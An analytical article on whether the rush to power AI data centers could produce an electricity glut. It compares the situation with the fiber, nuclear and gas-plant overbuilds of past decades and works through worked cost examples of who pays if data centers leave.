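Utilities often pay no penalty when late equipment delays a grid connection, according to SemiAnalysis, even though they may require large deposits or long-term payment commitments from developers. In 2026, the data center company Switch arranged a multibillion-dollar letter-of-credit facility to back such commitments. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Arshad that 50 to 60 percent of projects would take longer than the one to two years their developers expect.

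The federal government is trying to speed up connections. On June 18, 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate grid, issued six orders finding that the rules of major grid operators for connecting large customers appeared inadequate. It told them to address five issues:

- faster handling of requests for transmission service
- who pays for new transmission
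- power plants located at data centers
- services for customers that can reduce their use
- joint studies of data centers and the plants built near them to supply them

FERC commissioner David LaCerte said the agency would impose its own solutions if the operators didn't act. The orders don't add generating capacity, and connecting data centers faster could make a shortage worse if power plants still wait 55 months. That makes the last three issues the most important, since each concerns customers that bring supply or need less of it.

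Some states are moving in the opposite direction by restricting new data centers. *Data Center Forecasts Keep Climbing and So Does Public Opposition* (Gearino, Inside Climate News, 2026) reports that New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order in July 2026 creating the first statewide pause on new hyperscale data centers. Governor Greg Abbott's August pause on new grid connections for data centers in Texas could matter more for national supply and demand, because developers plan far more capacity in Texas than in New York.

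Local opposition may be the more lasting obstacle. On November 3, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, Arshad reported. In a University of Pennsylvania survey that summer, 61 percent of adults opposed new data centers in their area. McKinsey says communities postponed 4 GW of projects in the first quarter. At that rate, they would postpone 16 GW in a year, roughly what McKinsey's forecast implies developers will add in 2026. But postponed projects can resume or move, so the loss to national construction is probably much smaller.

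### How a shortage can hide a glut

A power shortage makes it hard to tell whether companies are building too many data centers. Suppose customers would pay for 10 GW of computing, developers have finished 14 GW of data centers, and the grid can power only 9 GW. Every data center with electricity is full and rental prices are high, so the industry seems to need more. Two years later the grid can power all 14 GW, but demand has grown only to 12 GW. The industry now has 2 GW of empty data centers, which it had already built when computing seemed scarce.

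The delay in getting power can make the eventual glut worse. It prolongs the high prices that attract new projects, and a new transmission line may allow several finished campuses to open at once. But if demand grows quickly enough, the delay gives it time to catch up with the new capacity, and the owners lose only the months they spent waiting.

Power companies face a similar problem when they treat a forecast shortage as a real one. PJM first hoped to make its special purchase in September 2026. It planned to offer contracts of up to 15 years at an average price of at most $555 per megawatt per day. Buying all 6,831 MW at that price would have cost about $1.4 billion a year, or $21 billion over 15 years. FERC suspended the plan for five months to settle some of its terms, and during that time utilities lowered their forecasts. PJM (2026) now plans to open bidding on March 1, 2027, and set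 the final amount on April 28, after utilities report how much new demand they consider firm.

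## Who pays if the data centers do not come?

If developers abandon their data center projects, other customers could probably use most of the power plants that utilities built for those projects. But in much of the country, the utility's other customers, including households, would have to pay for the plants.

McKinsey thinks new power assets are unlikely to become stranded because, unlike the fiber-optic networks of the early 2000s, they have other uses. But in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the energy analyst Amory Lovins (2025) warns of an "electricity bubble" and a "12-figure overbuild", or at least $100 billion.

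McKinsey's argument is about whether a plant stays useful, but a useful plant can still be stranded if it loses its income. London Economics International quotes the chief executive of the power company NextEra as saying in March 2025 that a gas plant like the one the company built in 2022 for $785 per kilowatt would now cost $2,400. If a company built one at the new price and the cost then fell back to $785, the plant would still run as well as before, but nobody would pay more than a third of its original cost because a buyer could build a new one for that.

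### Fiber: 500 times the capacity, four times the demand

Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, US companies increased the miles of long-distance fiber fivefold. New equipment also let each fiber carry about 100 times as much data, so potential capacity grew about 500-fold. Demand grew only fourfold, according to Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash*.

The companies had expected internet traffic to double every three or four months, but it was doubling about once a year. They also applied the internet's growth rate to the whole network. At the end of 1997, internet traffic took up only 10 percent of long-distance bandwidth. Voice calls and private data lines took up 45 percent each and were growing by 10 and 40 percent a year, respectively. At those rates, total demand would quadruple in four years, which is what happened. Coffman and Odlyzko had published the rates in 1998, so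 investors could have done this calculation early in the boom.

By April 2001, companies were using less than 3 percent of the long-distance network, according to the Dallas Fed. An analyst told the House Financial Services Committee in 2002 that telecom companies had raised over $2 trillion from banks and bondholders since 1996. Many of those companies went bankrupt, and their lenders and shareholders took the losses. The companies couldn't pass the cost of idle cable on to customers, because customers could buy from a competitor.

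Even some of the investment in fiber was later reused. Odlyzko's impression, posted on the NANOG mailing list for network engineers, is that much of the fiber from around 2000 never carried data, because better fiber became available. But companies had often buried four empty pipes and pulled fiber through only one, and some later used the spare pipes for the new fiber.

In the AI boom, the chips are the closest match for the fiber, since better technology can also make them obsolete within a few years. The buildings and power connections are more like the pipes. No upgrade will make existing gas plants produce 100 times as much electricity, so a power glut on the scale of the fiber glut isn't plausible. More efficient chips could still reduce demand for the electricity that power plants produce.

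### Five reactors and two kinds of contract

In the 1970s the Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of public utilities, began building five nuclear reactors with a total capacity of about 6 GW. Electricity demand in the Pacific Northwest had grown 7 percent a year for two decades, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact*. The region's utilities expected demand to keep growing by almost 5 percent a year.

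Those forecasts were partly circular, according to a history by the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, a regional planning body. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells the region's hydropower, prepared forecasts for many small utilities. The utilities submitted them to an industry committee, which added them up and reported the total back to Bonneville. The forecasters also assumed that customers would use just as much electricity if prices rose. They overestimated demand by 600 to 1,600 MW a year, roughly the output of half to one and a half reactors.

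Meanwhile, the estimated cost of the five reactors rose from $5 billion in 1975 to $24 billion in 1981. The Supply System finished only one of them, in 1984.

The contracts determined who paid for the failure. Bonneville had agreed to cover the costs of the first three reactors through its electricity rates, whether or not they ran. It raised those rates four times between December 1979 and November 1983, to more than six times their earlier level. In 2020 it still paid $87 million for the two of these reactors that the Supply System never completed, and the debt for all three runs until 2044.

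Eighty-eight utilities had signed take-or-pay contracts for the fourth and fifth reactors. In June 1983 the Washington Supreme Court ruled that the state's public utilities had no legal authority to sign them, according to Financial History (2022). The Supply System then defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, then the largest municipal default in US history. The bonds immediately lost nearly 90 percent of their value, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Electricity customers therefore lost money on three reactors and bondholders on the other two, though all five had the same builder and were based on the same forecasts.

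Some of this is uncomfortably similar to today. Bonneville told utilities they would face shortages if they didn't commit quickly, and everyone treated the contracts as safe. Large-load tariffs are probably legally safer than those contracts were, because state regulators approve them and private companies have broad powers to sign contracts. The plants differ too, since a half-built reactor is useless, while a large gas plant takes about four years to build and has other customers once finished.

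The one completed reactor supports McKinsey's point, since it still produces about 3 percent of the Northwest's electricity. It is less clear whether it has been worth the money. A 2013 study for an antinuclear group calculated that buying the same power on the market would have been over $200 million cheaper that fiscal year. A study for the reactor's owner found that keeping it open instead of replacing it with a gas plant would save customers $1.6 billion over its remaining life.

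### The gas plants of 2002

The closest precedent for overbuilding power plants is the rush to build gas plants after many states opened their electricity markets to competition in the 1990s. Independent companies built plants without a guaranteed set of customers. According to *Why it happened?* in Public Utilities Fortnightly, at the peak they planned to add 380 GW to an existing 750 GW, although demand was growing by only 2 to 3 percent a year. At that pace, demand would have taken 14 to 21 years to catch up.

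In September 2000, *US Heading For Merchant Plant Overdevelopment* (Seiple and Leitner, 2000) warned that parts of the country could have a glut within a year. By July 2002, companies had canceled or postponed nearly 82 GW that year, according to an estimate in the Los Angeles Times (2002). These changes came too late to stop the plants already under construction. The industry opened 77 GW in 2002 and another 51 GW in 2003, according to *Stressed merchant industry hopes for better days* (Power Magazine, 2006).

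*Excessive Entry and Investment in Deregulated Markets* (Hill, 2016) examines why independent developers built so many power plants after states opened their electricity markets. Before the reforms, a utility knew about every plant planned in its territory. Independent developers couldn't see each other's plans as clearly, and they took other companies' investments as a sign that more plants would be profitable. Cheap credit made the problem worse. States that opened their markets each added about 600 MW more capacity a year than other states, after accounting for differences in demand and fuel prices.

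Hill's estimates are good evidence that a plant can remain useful while its owner goes bankrupt. The extra plants in those states cost over $95 billion, but Hill puts the loss to the economy through 2013 at $11.2 billion, or about 12 percent of the plants' cost. Many owners did much worse. Private equity firms bought some of the distressed plants, and an investor who buys a plant cheaply can make money from it even if the first owner couldn't.

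How soon a plant became useful depended on where it was. In *A new dawn?*, Martin (2005) asked three forecasters about the glut. Entergy's territory in the South had almost 60 percent more generating capacity than its peak demand, while New York City and Long Island had too little to meet their own peaks and relied on imports. One forecaster said power could move between regions 80 to 90 percent of the time, but not at peak hours, when it was most valuable. Companies therefore had to build new plants in some regions while plants elsewhere sat idle. Another forecaster calculated that a typical modern gas plant spent $42 on fuel for each megawatt-hour, while electricity sold for about $40.

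Demand took a decade or two to absorb the surplus, according to Lovins. McKinsey now lists Louisiana, part of Entergy's territory, among the places where data centers will strain the grid most. That supports McKinsey's claim that power plants are eventually used, but a company with debts can't wait twenty years for demand to catch up.

Power companies couldn't quickly repeat the 2002 boom because gas turbines are scarce. The yearly additions of firm capacity that SemiAnalysis expects are only about a fifth of what opened in 2002. But each unneeded plant would cost more. The gas plants in Hill's study cost about $960 per kilowatt, compared with NextEra's $2,400. The losses would also fall on different people wherever a regulated utility, rather than an independent company, owns the plant.

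### Which assets could find another customer?

McKinsey treats power assets as a group, but some are much easier to reuse than others.

| Asset | Who else could use it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Gas plant near a city | Almost anyone on the local grid | Other plants may be cheaper to run |
| On-site generator | The grid, or a buyer who moves it | The site may have no way to export power |
| Substation for one campus | A new tenant, or another site that needs its transformers | Foundations and local wiring have to stay |
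| Remote transmission line | Towns or power plants along the route | It may end where nobody else needs power |

The gas plant is the safest of these, particularly if an old plant nearby is about to close. The utility might have had to replace the old plant anyway, so if the data center didn't come, it would have built the new plant a few years early.

On-site generators are harder to judge. Small engines are easy to move and should have many buyers while turbines are scarce. A large gas plant on a campus without a grid connection is much riskier, because the plant and its pipeline have only one customer and would be expensive to move.

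The value of a dedicated substation depends on whether the campus finds a new tenant. If it doesn't, the transformers are the most valuable part. London Economics International reported in 2025 that new transformers took an average of three years to arrive and sometimes as long as five, so another utility would probably want them.

The remote line is the riskiest if it serves only one campus. A line between two regions is less risky because it can carry surplus power to places that need it. It could even become more valuable if utilities built too many plants, as the forecasters' comments about bottlenecks in 2005 suggest.

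### A customer leaves after five years

A regulated utility can recover the cost of a plant from its customers if state regulators consider the investment prudent. They add the cost to the utility's rate base, the total investment on which it may earn a return. Each year customers pay for depreciation, which returns part of the original investment, and for an approved profit and interest on the rest:

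yearly fixed cost = depreciation + rate of return × cost not yet recovered

Customers also pay for fuel, staff and maintenance. If one customer leaves, the plant's fixed cost hardly changes, so regulators divide it among the remaining customers at the next rate review.

Regulators can make shareholders absorb the cost of an imprudent investment, but they judge prudence by what the utility knew at the time. A utility with a signed contract and a reasonable forecast has a good defense even if the customer later leaves.

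Suppose a utility builds a 1 GW gas plant for one data center. At NextEra's price, the plant costs $2.4 billion. It lasts 30 years and earns an assumed 8 percent return. Depreciation is $80 million a year, and adding the return brings the first year's fixed cost to $272 million. If the data center leaves after five years, it will have paid $1.3 billion toward the plant, but only $400 million of that will have reduced the original investment. The utility will still have $2 billion to recover.

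If terms like AEP Ohio's applied to the plant's fixed cost, the data center would owe 85 percent of that cost for three more years, or about $600 million. The utility might also sell the plant's capacity to others. The table uses two prices from PJM's capacity auctions: about $29 per megawatt per day, for the year beginning in June 2024, and the recent maximum of $325. It assumes that the utility's other customers use 20 TWh a year, about as much as 2 million households.

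| What happens | Cost to other customers, year 6 | Cost to other customers, year 9 | Average household's monthly bill, year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exit fee; capacity unsold | $240m | $221m | +$10.30 |
| No exit fee; capacity sold at $29 | $229m | $210m | +$9.80 |
| No exit fee; capacity sold at $325 | $121m | $102m | +$5.20 |
| Minimum payments and exit fee; capacity unsold | $36m | $221m | +$1.50 |
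| Minimum payments and exit fee; capacity sold at $325 | –$83m | $102m | –$3.50 |

(The table leaves out any profit from selling electricity, which would reduce the cost to other customers.)

The exit fee protects households well for three years and then runs out, with almost $1.8 billion still to recover. If power is scarce, three years may be enough time for the utility to find another customer. But if many data centers leave at once, capacity prices will probably be low when the utility needs to sell. McKinsey's argument that other customers can use the plant is therefore weakest in a general AI slump.

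Minimum payments also protect other customers while the data center is still operating. If the campus used only half the capacity it had reserved and paid only for what it used, other customers would cover half of the plant's fixed cost. With an 85 percent minimum, they would cover 15 percent.

Other customers may have to take over part of the cost even if everything goes to plan. London Economics International puts the life of a data center at about 15 years, compared with 30 to 40 for a gas plant. After 15 years the plant in the example would still have $1.2 billion of unrecovered cost. The data center may well stay longer, since its owner can install new servers in the same building, but a utility can't count on that without a contract.

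### Do data centers raise other people's bills?

A large customer can lower other people's bills by sharing the cost of existing plants and lines. McKinsey says growth in demand could make electricity more affordable, but only if the new customers connect to the grid. London Economics International says a utility serving a large customer can buy bigger transformers, which cost less per unit of capacity. It says these savings depend on the customer arriving and staying long enough to cover the initial investment.

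Suppose a utility has $1 billion of yearly fixed costs and sells 20 TWh a year, so the price of each megawatt-hour includes $50 for fixed costs. A new data center buys 8 TWh a year at the same rate and contributes $400 million a year toward fixed costs. If the plants and lines it needs cost $300 million a year, other customers save $100 million. If they cost $600 million, other customers pay an extra $200 million.

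Bills are most likely to fall where the utility has spare capacity. If it has to build new plants, rates based on older, cheaper ones may not cover the cost. Gas plant costs have tripled since 2022, which makes a shortfall more likely and is a good reason to charge data centers for the equipment they need instead of an average rate.

The evidence for higher bills is more specific than the evidence for savings. A Virginia state study that Lovins cites found that data center-related costs could raise household bills by $14 to $37 a month by 2040, before inflation. Virginia has more data centers than any other state, so this projection is a poor guide to the rest of the country. McKinsey does not estimate how much customers might save.

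Some utilities also give data centers a discount. Colorado's largest utility has offered 3 cents per kilowatt-hour off for ten years, according to Lovins, and other customers make up the lost revenue. For a campus drawing a steady 20 MW, the discount would be worth about $5 million a year. Lovins also cites Harvard Law School research that found utilities often try to shift data center costs to existing customers and keep the relevant figures confidential. Outsiders then can't check whether a particular contract protects households.

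Customers can end up paying for data centers that are never built, even where independent companies own the power plants. If developers cancel the unbuilt projects that account for most of the data center costs in PJM's December 2025 auction, customers will still owe the power companies for the capacity PJM bought. Exit fees in utility contracts can't recover that money from developers that never signed such a contract.

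### How likely is an electricity bubble?

Lovins's warning is based partly on past forecasts that overestimated demand. RMI, an energy research group, found that between 2006 and 2023 US utilities' five-year demand forecasts were 8 percent too high on average, and their ten-year forecasts 17 percent too high. An 8 percent error in total US electricity use today would be about 340 TWh, nearly twice what data centers used in 2024. The coal industry was much further off in 1999, when it claimed that information technology would need half of the country's electricity by 2020.

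Lovins also argues that conventional power plants are a bad match for AI, because a plant takes 20 to 30 years to pay back its cost while the energy AI needs for each task may fall by about 75 percent a year. A company that builds a plant for AI alone is betting that AI use will grow fast enough to outweigh those savings for decades.

AI use would have to quadruple each year to offset those savings, and so far it has grown at least that fast. Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate was tenfold growth. In May 2025, Lovins thought data centers might account for a quarter of US electricity growth over the rest of the decade. They accounted for about half in 2025.

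The strongest reply to Lovins is that the country isn't on course to have many spare power plants, even if McKinsey's data center forecast is far too high. If the much lower forecast by Smith and colleagues is right, growth in other electricity use would still limit the surplus to about 7 GW in 2030. Building that much gas capacity at $2,400 per kilowatt would cost about $17 billion, well below Lovins's figure of at least $100 billion. Utilities could also reduce the surplus by closing old coal plants sooner.

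This makes a national electricity bubble unlikely before 2030, but it is weak evidence about plants that open later. It also doesn't protect a utility that has built for a few large customers. According to Lovins, five companies made up 80 percent of the data center growth that Dominion Energy expected in Virginia. If one of them changed its plans, Dominion's other customers could be left with a large bill even while the rest of the country was short of power.

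To address that local risk, Lovins proposes that regulators require developers to guarantee their payments with bonds or insurance. Insurers would charge more for customers they considered likely to leave. In the gas plant example, full protection after five years would mean insuring $2 billion. If an insurer saw a 10 percent chance that the data center would leave then and expected no income from other buyers, it would need at least $200 million to cover the risk.

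Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 1 GW campus costs about $41 billion, so that premium would add half a percent to the cost. Even paying for the whole power plant would add only 6 percent. A hyperscaler could afford either, though a small developer might struggle to find an insurer. But states compete for data centers, and a state that demanded a full guarantee could lose projects to a neighbor that required only three years of payments.
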